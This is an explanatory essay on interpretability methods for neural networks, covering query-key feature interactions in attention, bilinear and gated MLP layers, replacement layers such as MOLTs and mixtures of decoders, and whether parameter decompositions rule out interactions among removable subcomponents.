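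The rotation comes from rotary position embeddings, a common way to give a model information about word order. Suppose both write directions are (1, 0), and each token of distance rotates one of them by 30 degrees. The coupling is then 1 at distance 0, 0.87 at distance 1, 0 at distance 3 and −1 at distance 6. The same pair of readings therefore raises the score of a nearby token and lowers that of a distant one. Real heads combine many rotation speeds, so they can favor more complicated ranges of distance.

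Bushnaq and colleagues define two measures from this formula. The data-dependent interaction strength is a single term of the sum, evaluated on a particular prompt. The static interaction strength replaces the readings with the lengths of the read vectors, so it describes the weights at each distance without a prompt. Its only input from the data is the sign of each subcomponent's average reading on tokens where that subcomponent is important, which is needed to tell whether a pair usually raises or lowers the score. The sign could mislead for a subcomponent whose readings are sometimes strongly positive and sometimes strongly negative.

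In the second attention layer of the 67-million-parameter model, 15 query and 48 key subcomponents have a noticeable role. They form 720 pairs, far fewer than the 10,000 in the example with latents, and the list of pairs is the same for every prompt.

### "It is" and "there is"

Query subcomponent 308 in this layer activates strongly on most copulas, which are verbs such as "is", "seems" and "remain" that link a subject to a description. Its causal importance also varies with the words before the verb. It is often causally important after "it", "there" or "here", but usually not after "she" or "they".

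The static strengths suggest why. Subcomponent 308 couples most strongly with two key subcomponents, mainly in one head and to a lesser extent in another. Key 218 is active on "it", and key 485 is most active on "there" but also responds to "here" and "it". If the readings are near zero on other words, each product works as an AND across two tokens:

| Earlier word | Current word | Query 308 reading | Key 218 reading | Their product |
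|---|---|---|---|---|
| it | is | large | large | large |
| she | is | large | small | small |
| it | ran | small | large | small |
| she | ran | small | small | small |

The condition about small readings matters because subcomponents can have negative readings, and the product of two negative readings is positive. A product is therefore an AND only when its factors are close to zero where the features are absent.

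On the prompts that Bushnaq and colleagues display, the data-dependent strength is large where a copula verb follows "it", and this happens in the same two heads. Together with the pattern of causal importance, this is good evidence for an "it + copula verb" detector. But the evidence consists of selected prompts and the weights, and Bushnaq and colleagues report no error rate for the detector and no test of what the model predicts without this pair. The formula guarantees that the score contains the product, but "copula verb" and "it" may not be accurate labels for the product's factors.

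The detector is less precise than its name suggests. It responds to "it" both as a dummy subject ("it is unusual") and as a real pronoun ("it is mine"). It also often responds when the verb and an unrelated "it" are in different sentences. A more accurate description of the rule would be "a copula verb here, and 'it' somewhere earlier".

Key 485 partly duplicates this work and adds "there is" and "here are". Since both pairs share the query reading, their sum is

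(reading of 308) × (coupling₁ × reading of 218 + coupling₂ × reading of 485)

The verb multiplies both key readings, while the two key readings add to each other.

### Pairs that depend mostly on distance

Such two-sided conditions seem to be the exception in this layer. The vast majority of the attention scores involve a subcomponent that is almost always active. The most common pair is query 316, which is causally important on 96.7% of tokens, with key 329, which is important on 99.8%. Their term is also a product, but since both factors are nearly always present, it carries almost no condition on the words. It depends mainly on distance, with a strong positive coupling for recent tokens and a weak or negative one further back. (The readings can still vary in size from token to token, so some influence of the content may remain.)

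Bushnaq and colleagues tested this pair more directly than they tested the copula detector. Removing query 316 greatly reduced attention to recent tokens in all the heads that normally attend there, whereas removing other query subcomponents made no visible difference to the average pattern. Removing 316 affects every pair that contains it, so in another test, on individual prompts, they subtracted only the product of 316 and 329 from the attention scores. The attention to recent tokens disappeared.

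Query 316 also combines with key 119, which is important on 16% of tokens, mostly punctuation, brackets, newlines and common words such as "the" and "and". Whether the two combine depends almost entirely on the key. Different heads attend most strongly at different distances, and one can attend to a boundary many tokens back. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that this helps the model close brackets and keep track of quotations.

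| Query | Key | Condition on current token | Condition on earlier token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 316 | 329 | almost none | almost none, but recent |
| 316 | 119 | almost none | punctuation or similar |
| 308 | 218 | copula verb | "it" |
| 308 | 485 | copula verb | "there", "here" or "it" |

All four pairs have a mixed difference when the baseline is a reading of zero for each factor. For the first two pairs, this baseline almost never occurs in text, because query 316 is nearly always important. To tell which products act as conjunctions in practice, we need to know how often each factor is present as well as the formula.

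### What the softmax adds

A head turns its scores into weights with a softmax:

weight of token j = exp(score of j) / Σ_k exp(score of k)

Each attention weight depends on every token's score, so a feature pair's effect on a token's weight depends on the other tokens' scores. Suppose a pair raises one token's score from 0 to 2, and there is only one other token. If the other token's score is 0, the weight rises from 0.50 to 0.88. If it is 5, the weight rises only from 0.01 to 0.05. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) likewise notes that scores between pairs of latents don't show whether a latent wins the competition for a query's attention.

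The softmax also creates interactions between pairs whose contributions to the score simply add. The word "it" can activate both key 218 and key 485. Suppose the score of "it" starts at 0, and each key's pair with query 308 adds 4. The table shows the attention weight on "it" when there is one other token to attend to.

| Rival's score | Neither pair | One pair | Both pairs | Mixed difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
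| 2 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 1.00 | −0.64 |
| 6 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.64 |

The two pairs resemble an OR against the weaker rival, where either pair is nearly enough, and an AND against the stronger one, where both are necessary. The pairs are the same in both rows, and only a third token differs. Gradients can miss the OR case altogether because the softmax is close to saturation there.

Some large terms in the score, however, have no effect on the weights because they add the same number to every token's score. In the expansion by Kamath and colleagues, this applies to any query latent multiplied by the key's bias, unless the model uses rotary positions. It also explains why distance is so important for the pair of 316 and 329. If the readings were constant and the coupling were the same at every distance, the pair would raise all scores equally and the weights would not change.

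A head may attend to a token only because negative feature pairs lower the scores of other tokens. Luger and colleagues tested one of Haiku's heads on 185 sentences that listed five cities as belonging to one country, although one was foreign. In 98% of cases, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any other city. The country's query pointed away from the keys of its own cities (mean cosine similarity −0.47) and was nearly unrelated to those of foreign ones (0.01). The negative pairs on the other four cities therefore explain the choice, and looking only at the foreign city's positive pairs would miss them. Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that their method calculates such negative terms but doesn't yet pick out the important ones automatically.

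The pairs still give an exact account of how much more weight "it" receives than another token, because the logarithm of the ratio of two tokens' weights is the difference between their scores. However, the head's output depends on the weights themselves, since the head multiplies the information it reads from each token by that token's weight. The full effect of attention can therefore involve three features at once, one in the query, one in the key and one in the copied information.

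### A toy model with a known product

Nobody knows in advance which products a decomposition of a language model should find. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, 2025) therefore applied SPD, the predecessor of VPD, to a toy model whose task requires induction. Each sequence contains 64 tokens. A special marker appears once at a random place and again at the end, and the model must predict the token that followed the first marker. The model has two attention layers with one head each and no MLPs or normalisation, so all its nonlinear computation is in attention.

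The expected solution has two steps. In the first layer, the token after the first marker (the target) attends to that marker and records what came before it. In the second layer, the final marker attends to the target and copies its identity. The second step is an AND across two tokens, "this is the marker" and "the token before you was the marker". SPD had room for 100 subcomponents per matrix and used very few:

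| Matrix | First layer | Second layer |
|---|---|---|
| Query | 1, on the target | 1, on the final marker |
| Key | 1, mainly on the first marker | 1, on the target |
| Value | 1, on the first marker | 11, on the target |

In the second layer, SPD recovered the expected product as one query-key pair, and the resulting attention pattern was almost identical to the original (a divergence of 0.002). SPD also found 11 value subcomponents, about five of which are active at a time, probably because there are 128 possible tokens to distinguish.

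The result for the first layer is less convincing because its attention pattern had a divergence of 0.385 from the original. Christensen and Smith interpret its key as matching each token with the position after it. When they left positional information out of the target's query, the target's attention to the marker fell from 1.0 to 0.09, so position matters in the original model. But a single pair multiplies one number from the query by one number from the key, so it ranks the earlier tokens in the same order for every query with a positive reading. It cannot by itself make every token attend most to the one just before it.

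The causal importances may supply the missing part of the match, because they switch the query subcomponent on at the target and off almost everywhere else. Christensen and Smith let the network that predicts them use attention, because the importance of a key or value can depend on which other tokens attend to it. That network can detect which token follows the marker, so it could do some of the matching that the original model does with its weights. Training with random masks should discourage this, but the published reconstruction losses are for masks set to exactly the predicted importances, and the paper reports no test with adversarial masks. Christensen and Smith list a better definition of causal importance "for computations with feature interactions" as future work.

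## Can interactions be read exactly when a layer multiplies?

They can, but only for one layer at a time, and only if multiplication is the layer's sole nonlinear step. The query-key scores in attention are one example. An MLP has the same property if it multiplies two linear readings of its input instead of applying an activation function such as GELU. This design is a bilinear MLP:

hidden = (Wx) ⊙ (Vx)

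output = P × hidden

The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. Each neuron's value is the product of two dot products with the residual stream, one using a row of W and the other a row of V. P is the down-projection.

Sharkey (2023), in *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability*, explained why this form should be easier to analyse. A ReLU layer also multiplies each linear reading, by 1 for neurons that are on and by 0 for the others. But we can only find these multipliers by running the layer, so we can't tell from the formula which features switch a neuron on. In a bilinear layer, the multiplier is Vx, which we can trace back to features like any other linear reading. Sharkey hoped this would let researchers study how a layer builds its features from simpler ones, instead of listing a possibly exponential number of them.

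### The interaction matrix

Take a single neuron with two inputs, where the row of W is (1, 2) and the row of V is (3, 1). Its value is

(x₁ + 2x₂)(3x₁ + x₂) = 3x₁² + 7x₁x₂ + 2x₂²

We can write this as xᵀBx, where each entry of B is the coefficient of one product of inputs. Multiplying out the two rows gives the matrix on the left. The entries 1 and 6 both multiply x₁x₂, so only their sum matters, and we can replace each with their average, as on the right:

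| | x₁ | x₂ | | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 3 | 1 | | 3 | 3.5 |
| x₂ | 6 | 2 | | 3.5 | 2 |

The diagonal entries give the effect of each input alone, and the off-diagonal entries give the interaction. Raising both inputs from 0 to 1 gives a mixed difference of 12 − 3 − 2 + 0 = 7, which is twice the off-diagonal entry of 3.5. The mixed difference is 7 from any starting point, as long as each input rises by 1.

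The same holds for a whole layer. For any output direction u, adding up the neurons' matrices, weighted by how much each neuron writes along u, gives a single symmetric matrix Q. If features A and B have the directions d_A and d_B and the strengths a and b, their interaction is

2ab × (d_Aᵀ Q d_B)

The bracket contains only weights and feature directions, so nothing else on the token can change it. But in a ReLU or GELU neuron, a third feature can change how A and B interact by moving the sum across the threshold. A single bilinear layer also has no three-way interactions, so the pairwise interactions describe it completely.

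Biases don't change this, because the linear and constant terms they add fit into the same matrix if we treat the bias as an extra input that always equals 1. Pearce and colleagues left biases out of most of their models and found that this did no harm.

### Eigenvectors

With a 768-dimensional stream, Q has about 295,000 distinct entries for every output direction. Pearce and colleagues shorten the list with an eigendecomposition, which rewrites the output as a sum of squares:

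xᵀQx = λ₁(v₁ · x)² + λ₂(v₂ · x)² + …

The eigenvectors v_i are perpendicular directions of length one, and the eigenvalues λ_i set the size and sign of their contributions. For the product x₁x₂, this gives two terms with eigenvalues of 1/2 and −1/2:

x₁x₂ = (x₁ + x₂)²/4 − (x₁ − x₂)²/4

At (2, 3), the terms are 6.25 and −0.25, which sum to 6. At (2, 0), they are 1 and −1, which cancel. A conjunction of two features can therefore appear as a pair of eigenvectors with opposite eigenvalues, whose contributions cancel unless both features are present.

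The eigenvectors don't interact, since each contributes a separate squared term, but those squares still contain the interaction between x₁ and x₂. Whether a layer's inputs interact therefore depends on the directions we use to describe them, and the eigendecomposition doesn't guarantee that its directions are meaningful features. Pearce and colleagues expect that requiring the directions to be perpendicular will become a problem when many eigenvalues are large.

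### Digits and negation

Pearce and colleagues first applied the method to a one-layer classifier of handwritten digits, using the output direction for each digit. Only a few of the 512 eigenvalues per digit were large, and keeping a handful of eigenvectors lowered accuracy by about 0.01%. Many of these eigenvectors looked like parts of digits. For the digit 5, the two with the largest positive eigenvalues detected the top stroke at different positions. Retraining the model from a new random start produced leading eigenvectors with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 0.9 to the old ones.

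They also tried a puzzle with a known answer, in which a classifier labels an image "true" if it resembles either a particular image of a 1 or the negative of that image. They trained a bilinear model on this task because their method doesn't work on the puzzle's original network. One eigenvalue (0.19) was far larger than the rest, and its eigenvector matched the hidden image. A single eigenvector is enough because its overlap with the input is squared, and the square is large whether the overlap is strongly positive or negative.

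Pearce and colleagues also trained a six-layer bilinear transformer with 33 million parameters on simple children's stories, and sparse autoencoders on the inputs and outputs of its MLPs. One output latent is active on words such as "not" and "wasn't" and raises the scores of positive words, such as "safe" in "it was not safe". Its 15 strongest interactions follow an AND pattern. In its interaction matrix, input latents for negation have large positive entries with input latents that favor negative words. Either kind alone has almost no effect. The matrix also has two outlying eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66, much like the product in the example. An approximation using only the eigenvectors for these two eigenvalues had a correlation of 0.66 with the latent's actual activation, and 0.76 at large activations. Pearce and colleagues say they picked this circuit because it was a good example.

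A broader test covered the output latents of this model and two larger ones, with 162 and 335 million parameters. On tokens where a latent was active, one eigenvector gave an average correlation of about 0.65, and two gave more than 0.75 for most latents. A correlation of 0.75 corresponds to a little over half of the variance, so a few interactions roughly describe a typical latent.

The number of eigenvectors needed also depends on the autoencoder. Pearce and colleagues trained autoencoders on one layer of the largest model for different lengths of time. The average correlation using two eigenvectors rose from 0.17 after the shortest training to 0.59 after training 16 times as long, while the reconstruction error fell only from 0.17 to 0.15. The model's weights were the same each time, so whether the list of interactions is short depends partly on the latents used to describe the output.

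The exact formula also covers the computation only up to the layer's output. The autoencoders keep the 30 most active latents on each token, so whether an output latent is active depends on how active the other latents are as well as on its own sum of products. The input latents reconstruct the stream imperfectly, and the model adds another nonlinear step by rescaling the stream before each MLP. Even so, the MLP's own computation is completely explicit, and this is usually the hardest part to trace.

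### What a bilinear model costs

Nobody can read an existing language model this way unless its designers chose bilinear layers, so the cost in quality matters. Most current models use SwiGLU, a gated MLP. Pearce and colleagues compared the two in small transformers trained on the children's stories:

| | Bilinear | ReGLU (gated with ReLU) | SwiGLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss after the same number of passes through the data | 1.337 | 1.332 | 1.321 |
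| Loss after the same training time | 1.337 | 1.337 | 1.336 |

SwiGLU reached the bilinear model's final loss with 6% fewer passes through the data, but each pass took longer, so the difference almost disappeared at equal training time.

*Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant* describes larger models, 500-million-parameter transformers with bilinear MLPs and attention without softmax. They needed about 4% more batches of data to match the usual design, though because of several caveats the author's estimate ranges from 15% worse to 10% better. Both results suggest a small loss in performance, but they come from models much smaller than those in commercial use.

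### What the gate spoils

A gated MLP also multiplies two readings, but applies an activation function to one of them first:

hidden = σ(Vx) ⊙ (Wx)

In SwiGLU, σ is the Swish function, t × sigmoid(t), where the sigmoid rises smoothly from 0 to 1. If v and w are one neuron's rows of V and W, its value is

sigmoid(v · x) × (v · x) × (w · x)

The last two factors form a bilinear neuron, and the sigmoid in front makes the interactions depend on context. Suppose feature A adds 2 to the gate reading v · x, feature B sets the other reading to 3, and feature C affects only the gate. In a bilinear neuron, the mixed difference of A and B is 2 × 3 = 6 with or without C. In the SwiGLU neuron, it is 3 × (Swish(2) − Swish(0)) = 5.3 without C. If C subtracts 4 from the gate reading, the mixed difference becomes 3 × (Swish(−2) − Swish(−4)) = −0.5. No fixed matrix entry can represent this interaction, because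 C greatly shrinks it and reverses its sign.

*Divine Benevolence is an x²* (2026) describes multiplicative layers with a ReLU gate as piecewise quadratic, whereas an ordinary ReLU layer is piecewise linear. As long as the same gates stay on, the gated layer is exactly bilinear and its interaction matrix is exact. When a gate switches, one neuron's products enter or leave the matrix. In an ordinary ReLU layer, as in the earlier AND function, interactions occur only at the boundaries between linear pieces.

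Guy Dar (2026), in *Brain Dump on Parameter Decompositions, Transcoders, etc*, uses the same factoring to connect gated layers with parameter decomposition. Each neuron of a bilinear layer contributes one simple piece to the layer's full table of interactions. SwiGLU multiplies each piece by an input-dependent sigmoid between 0 and 1. In Dar's account, SPD has the same form, with causal importance in place of the sigmoid. He concludes that a SwiGLU layer is, in its architecture, an SPD decomposition of the bilinear layer with the same weights. He proposes initializing decompositions and transcoders from a model's own matrices, with rows duplicated and slightly perturbed, before training them.

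The analogy concerns only the form of the equations. SPD's training keeps the output close to the original network's, but nothing in a SwiGLU layer's training makes its output match that of its bilinear counterpart, and the two outputs generally differ. For example, a neuron with readings of −2 and 3 has a value of −6 in the bilinear layer and −0.7 in the SwiGLU layer. Dar emphasizes that he tested none of his claims.

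Dar gives a proof, in an appendix to the post, that the two layers share some structure. As an input grows longer in a fixed direction x, each sigmoid approaches either 0 or 1. In the direction −x, the same sigmoids approach the opposite values, so the two SwiGLU outputs, divided by the squared length of the input, add up to the bilinear output. At least one of them must be at least half as strong as the bilinear output. An important direction in the bilinear layer therefore stays fairly important in the SwiGLU layer, for x or for −x. However, this holds only as the input's length grows without limit, and Dar points out that most models with these layers don't allow that. SwiGLU may also have stronger directions that the bilinear analysis would miss.

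Another option is to remove the gate's nonlinearity by further training. Pearce and colleagues gradually replaced the Swish functions in TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, with linear ones over 120 million tokens, then trained it for another 280 million. The final loss was 2.217, compared with 2.168 for a copy that had the same extra training but kept the Swish functions, and the gap was still shrinking when training ended. Interactions can be read exactly from the new layers, but they belong to the retrained model, and the original may have computed the same answers using the nonlinearity.

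A third possibility is to leave the model alone and approximate its layers. Belrose and Rigg (2025), in *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form*, derived formulas for the polynomial that best matches an MLP or gated layer on normally distributed inputs. For a small ReLU network trained on handwritten digits, the best quadratic explained over 95% of the variance in the outputs, even at the end of training. (The exact solution took too much computation for realistic inputs in the quadratic case, so they adjusted this polynomial by ordinary training.)

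A good average fit can still misrepresent a particular interaction. If two features are each either 0 or 1, the quadratic ab equals the AND function ReLU(a + b − 1) at all four combinations. But if both are 0.5, the AND function is 0 and ab is 0.25. Whether such differences matter in a language model depends on how often its features take intermediate values, which we can't learn from a test on digits.

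### Gated linear maps

If a model's layers don't multiply in a readable way, researchers can also train replacement layers that do. In their note on sparse mixtures of linear transforms, or MOLTs, Lindsey and colleagues proposed replacing a latent's fixed decoder vector with a linear map of the input:

output = Σ_t φ(e_t · x − b_t) × (U_t V_t x)

The first factor is a gate with its own reading direction e_t and threshold b_t. The activation function φ and a sparsity penalty keep most gates at zero. When a gate is on, the unit applies the matrix U_t V_t to the whole stream vector, so its output depends on what else the token contains. These matrices have limited rank, so each responds to a limited number of directions. The best mixture Lindsey and colleagues found had 16 transforms of rank 32 for every one of rank 512, with intermediate numbers at the ranks in between.

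They motivate the design with addition, for which transcoders learned lookup-table latents such as "6 plus 9". Suppose a model represents a number's last digit as an angle, with 36 degrees for each unit. Adding 6 then rotates the angle by 216 degrees, which takes the digit 9 from 324 to 540 degrees, the same angle as 180, the position of 5. A single transform that switches on when one of the numbers ends in 6 could perform this rotation for any last digit of the other number, whereas a lookup table needs ten latents. A gated linear map can represent this rotation, but whether a trained mixture uses it depends on how the model arranges its numbers.

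Lindsey and colleagues trained both designs on the middle layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku with equal numbers of parameters. With the same number of active units, the smallest mixtures had a lower reconstruction error than transcoders trained with 1,024 times as much computation. This comparison favors the mixtures, because an active transform can have a rank of 512 while an active latent always has a rank of one. Counting active units therefore understates how much of the mixture a reader has to understand.

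The slopes of a layer's outputs with respect to its inputs, given by the Jacobian, are a better test of faithfulness. In Anthropic's 18-layer model, the mixtures matched the original MLP's Jacobian considerably better than the transcoders did, and their match was more stable as the replacement layers grew. This is partly because a few active transforms can respond to small changes in hundreds of independent directions, whereas a transcoder can respond in at most one direction per active latent.

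A transform does not write in a fixed direction, so there are no virtual weights between transforms. Lindsey and colleagues instead trained sparse autoencoders before and after the layer and measured how strongly each earlier latent affects each later one through a given transform. The raw numbers were hard to interpret, probably because of interference. They had more success with attribution graphs for single prompts, in which each edge is labelled with the transforms that carried it.

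Such a label restores some of what a linear edge omits. If B reaches a later latent through a transform whose gate detects A, the edge and its label represent the condition "B, when A is present". But Lindsey and colleagues' examples are mixed. In one, a "Paris" latent received input from a "France" latent through a "France" transform, so the label adds little. Many other edges ran through transforms that select words such as "is" or "Assistant". The gate is also a threshold on a sum, so if it requires two features at once, its inputs raise the same difficulty as those of a transcoder latent.

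### Mixture of Decoders

Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice*, independently developed a similar layer, the Mixture of Decoders, or MxD. It keeps an ordinary set of neurons and multiplies their output by sparse gates:

z = φ(Eᵀx)

a = the K largest entries of Gᵀx, with the rest set to zero

output = Σ_n a_n (W_nᵀ z)

Each W_n is the decoder of one "expert", a whole down-projection that is active only on some tokens. For GPT-2 small, Oldfield and colleagues used 21,490 experts. Storing a separate decoder for each would take about 51 billion numbers, so they share most of the weights. Every expert uses the same decoder D and rescales each output coordinate by its own factors c_n. The sum then simplifies to

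output = (Cᵀa) ⊙ (Dᵀz)

where the rows of C are the vectors c_n. For example, let Dᵀz be (3, 5), and let two experts have the factors (1, 0.5) and (−1, 2) and the gate values 2 and 1. The combined factors are 2 × (1, 0.5) + 1 × (−1, 2) = (1, 3), so the output is (3, 15). If none of an expert's factors is zero, its decoder has the same rank as D, and a small number of active experts doesn't restrict the output to a few directions.

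Oldfield and colleagues trained MxDs and two kinds of transcoder on layers of four language models with up to 3 billion parameters. Replacing a layer with an MxD always damaged the model's predictions less than replacing it with a transcoder with the same number of active units, and the reconstruction error was up to ten times smaller. Individual experts were about as good as latents at detecting known topics, such as news categories, and at steering the model's text.

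These results make MxDs attractive as replacement layers, but MxDs are less helpful for reading interactions. The neurons in z are dense and apply GELU or Swish, as in the original model, so interactions inside z are as hard to trace as before. In the version for Llama-3.2-3B, z is itself a gated product, and the expert gate multiplies it again. MxDs make only this last multiplication explicit. They also keep only the K largest gates, so a feature that activates one expert can push another out. Oldfield and colleagues also tried ReLU neurons, which would be somewhat easier to analyse, but these were much less accurate.

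### Between a latent and a weight component

Transforms and experts share some properties with transcoder latents and some with the subcomponents of a weight matrix:

| Unit | When it is active | What it writes |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoder latent | its reading exceeds a threshold | one fixed direction |
| MOLT transform | its gate exceeds a threshold | a low-rank linear map of the stream |
| MxD expert | its gate is among the K largest | a linear map of the layer's neurons |
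| VPD subcomponent | always, though often removable | one fixed direction, scaled by its reading |

A transform has a gate that is part of the computation, as a latent does. It also applies a matrix to whatever the stream contains, as a group of subcomponents does, so the features it carries add up linearly once the gate is fixed. In Cao and colleagues' terms, a transform separates gating from reading, whereas a transcoder latent does both with one vector. A transform also reads and writes along many directions.

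The matrices in a MOLT are trained on the layer's inputs and outputs, and they don't have to sum to the original weights. Goodfire's researchers therefore group MOLTs with transcoders, as alternatives to their own decomposition. Like a latent, a transform can carry out a computation that the original layer doesn't contain, although the better match of the Jacobians suggests that this happens less often than with latents.

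### More than one layer

A second bilinear layer multiplies the outputs of the one before it. If the earlier layer computes ab and cd, the later one can compute abcd. The mixed difference of A and B is then ab × cd, which depends on C and D as well, and no single entry of either layer's matrix contains it. Each further layer doubles the degree of the polynomial, so L layers can have a degree of up to 2ᴸ. For 768 inputs, the number of possible terms for each output direction grows as follows:

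| Bilinear layers | Highest degree | Possible terms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | about 300,000 |
| 2 | 4 | about 15 billion |
| 3 | 8 | about 3 × 10¹⁸ |

Attention makes the degree grow faster. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues, 2026) uses a form of attention that replaces the softmax with the product of two scores. Each score has degree 2, and multiplying their product by the copied information gives degree 5. A transformer block with this attention and a bilinear MLP has a degree of up to 10, and two blocks up to 100.

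Trained networks may use only a small part of this space. In *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models*, Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues (2025) stacked bilinear layers to classify photographs of house numbers. With three layers, the model reached 85.4% accuracy, compared with 87.3% for a ReLU network of the same depth. They could discard about 70% of the dimensions between layers without losing accuracy. In the first two layers, products with the constant input made up about 90% of the interaction matrices' norm. These products are linear effects, so most of the real interactions occurred in the last layer, and they could trace that layer's eigenvectors back to recognisable digits.

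They found this structure only by decomposing each layer together with the rest of the network. At one connection between layers, they found about 3 effective dimensions this way, but 166 when they analyzed the layer alone. Reading the layers one at a time is exact, but it can make a network look much more complicated than it is. Dooms and colleagues expect deeper models to contain interactions that span several layers and are harder to interpret.

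Some questions about a deep bilinear network have exact answers even though the network has too many terms to write out. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues compute the similarity of two such networks layer by layer, without constructing the full polynomial. Their score is 1 only if the two networks compute the same function, up to a positive scaling factor. They tested it on a house-number classifier that they trained to label any image with a small black diamond as a 9. Comparing outputs on normal images missed this change because none contained the diamond, but the score detected it and located it in the output for 9. The score doesn't list the interactions used to recognise the diamond, so a researcher would still have to find them in the layers' matrices.

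## Does being removable in any combination rule out interactions?

Being removable in any combination rules out interactions only among subcomponents that are unimportant on a given input, and only in their effect on the model's output. VPD's training objective is for every set of subcomponents containing the important ones to reproduce the original output. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that subcomponents that meet this objective will tend to interact little. If so, the nonlinear steps that the linear edges leave out may be simple enough to describe.

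### Which pairs the requirement covers

If the requirement holds exactly, multiplying the unimportant subcomponents by any factors between 0 and 1 leaves the output on a given input unchanged. The mixed difference for every pair of these factors is then zero, so no two unimportant subcomponents could interact in their effect on the output.

Trained decompositions meet the requirement only approximately. Suppose a score stays within ε of its original value whichever factors are removed. The mixed difference of a pair can still be as large as 4ε, because it adds two scores that may each be ε too high and subtracts two that may each be ε too low.

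Testing only complete removal can miss an effect that appears at intermediate factors. Suppose a subcomponent with factor m feeds two neurons that together contribute ReLU(m) − 2 ReLU(m − 0.5) to the output. The contribution is 0 at both m = 1 and m = 0, so the subcomponent looks removable, but at m = 0.5 the contribution is 0.5.

On an average token, 205 of the 67-million-parameter model's 9,972 active subcomponents are important. That gives three kinds of pair:

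| Pair | Number at an average token | Does the requirement exclude an interaction? |
|---|---|---|
| Both unimportant | about 47.7 million | yes, in the output |
| One important, one not | about 2 million | no |
| Both important | 20,910 | no |

The last row contains the interactions that a circuit has to explain. For example, both inputs of an AND are in this row, and their interaction can be arbitrarily strong without violating the requirement.

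The OR in the middle row is easier to overlook. Only one of its two inputs has to count as important, as in the pruned graphs. Only removing that input would reveal the interaction, and the requirement never involves removing it.

The requirement also allows interactions inside the network that later layers discard. An unimportant subcomponent can push a neuron across its threshold without changing the output if no later layer depends on that neuron.

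### Components that cancel

The requirement can also make two components count as important even if they don't interact. If A adds 1 to a score and B subtracts 1, they cancel, but neither can be removed separately because removing only one changes the output. Their mixed difference is still zero, since their effects add.

Cancelling pairs show an interaction if we measure the distance from the original output instead of the score. The distance is 0 with both components present, 1 with either alone and 0 with neither, which gives a mixed difference of −2. VPD's loss is such a distance, so a high loss under some combination of removals doesn't by itself imply an interaction in the model's scores.

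Whether a cancelling pair counts as important also depends on how the pieces are grouped. If A and B belong to one component, a single factor m scales both, so their total effect is m − m = 0 for every m and the component is unimportant. VPD tests subcomponents separately and groups them afterwards. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the test stricter than necessary, but they don't know how much difference it makes in practice.

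### Why the requirement is so strict

If unimportant components didn't have to be removable in any combination, a decomposition could be a lookup table. Bushnaq and colleagues describe one that has a separate component for every text in the training data. Each component reproduces the model's output on its own text and counts as unimportant on all others. One further component, which is never important, makes the components sum to the model's weights. This decomposition reproduces every training output using one component per text, but it reveals nothing about how the model works.

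It fails once the unimportant components may be present in any combination, because components made for other texts would disturb the output. In a decomposition that passes, if the set S₁ explains the output on one text and S₂ explains it on another, the two sets together still give the right output on both texts. We can therefore combine explanations of single texts into an explanation of many.

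This restricts interactions between S₁ and S₂, but only on those two texts. A subcomponent is often unimportant because it reads almost nothing from the token, and then its presence would be harmless in nearly any decomposition. On a third text, where members of both sets read strongly, they may interact in ways that would not appear on either of the first two.

### The case for weak interactions

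Bushnaq and colleagues speculate that the training may explain why their rough measure of shared neurons gave encouraging results, because it is hard for many subcomponents to be removable when many of them interact.

They also argue that the original training should discourage interactions between unrelated circuits. If one MLP stores the city that contains the Eiffel Tower and also does arithmetic on the months of the year, an interaction between these two circuits could make either answer wrong. They expect more interaction among related subcomponents, such as those for closing brackets, and between the few subcomponents that are almost always active and nearly all the others.

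This makes it plausible that interactions come in small groups, but it is no reason to expect them to be weak within a group, where the model would have to compute conjunctions such as "an open bracket, and no comma just before".

Some of these conjunctions may also be hidden in the causal importances. One example is a subcomponent that passes a to the neuron ReLU(a + b − 1). When a = 1 and b = 0, the neuron is off whether or not we ablate the subcomponent, so the subcomponent's causal importance is 0. When a and b are both 1, the neuron needs the subcomponent to turn on. The subcomponent's causal importance is therefore an AND of the two features, and a list of important subcomponents would contain the result of the AND without showing how the model computes it.

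The network that predicts causal importance needs enough information to do this. For the toy models in the SPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues gave each subcomponent a tiny network that received only that subcomponent's reading. Such a network could not have distinguished the two cases, because a = 1 in both. The paper suggested giving it the readings of all the subcomponents. VPD uses an eight-layer transformer that receives the inputs to all 24 matrices at every position. Its published dimensions imply roughly 540 million weights, eight times as many as the model it helps to explain.

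### What an adversarial search finds

Nobody can test every combination of removals, so the result depends on the search method. Bushnaq and colleagues used gradient steps on 128 texts of 512 tokens to search for the subcomponent settings that changed the model's output the most. Each subcomponent kept the same setting on all the texts, and the search could not weaken it at tokens where it was fully important. The table gives the divergence from the original model's predictions.

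| Steps of the search | Divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

With random factors, the divergence is about 0.24. A model that gave all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary the same probability would have a divergence of at most ln 50,277, or 10.8 (assuming the usual natural logarithms). From 160 steps on, the altered model is therefore much worse than this uniform model, and it must be giving almost no probability to tokens that are likely under the original model.

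The requirement thus fails badly for some combinations. Interactions among supposedly unimportant subcomponents may be part of the reason, but additive effects could produce the same gap between random and adversarial factors. For example, a model could have 600 pairs of non-interacting subcomponents in which one member raises a score by 0.01 and the other lowers it by 0.01. With random factors, the pairs would no longer cancel exactly, and the score would typically shift by about 0.1. An adversarial search that removed the negative member of every pair would shift it by 6.

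The steep rise between 80 and 160 steps doesn't show whether the removals interact either, since it could come from a better search or from the way divergence grows with large changes in the scores. A more direct test would split the removals that the search found in half, apply each half separately and then both together, and compare the changes in the scores. If the two separate changes didn't sum to the joint change, the halves would interact.

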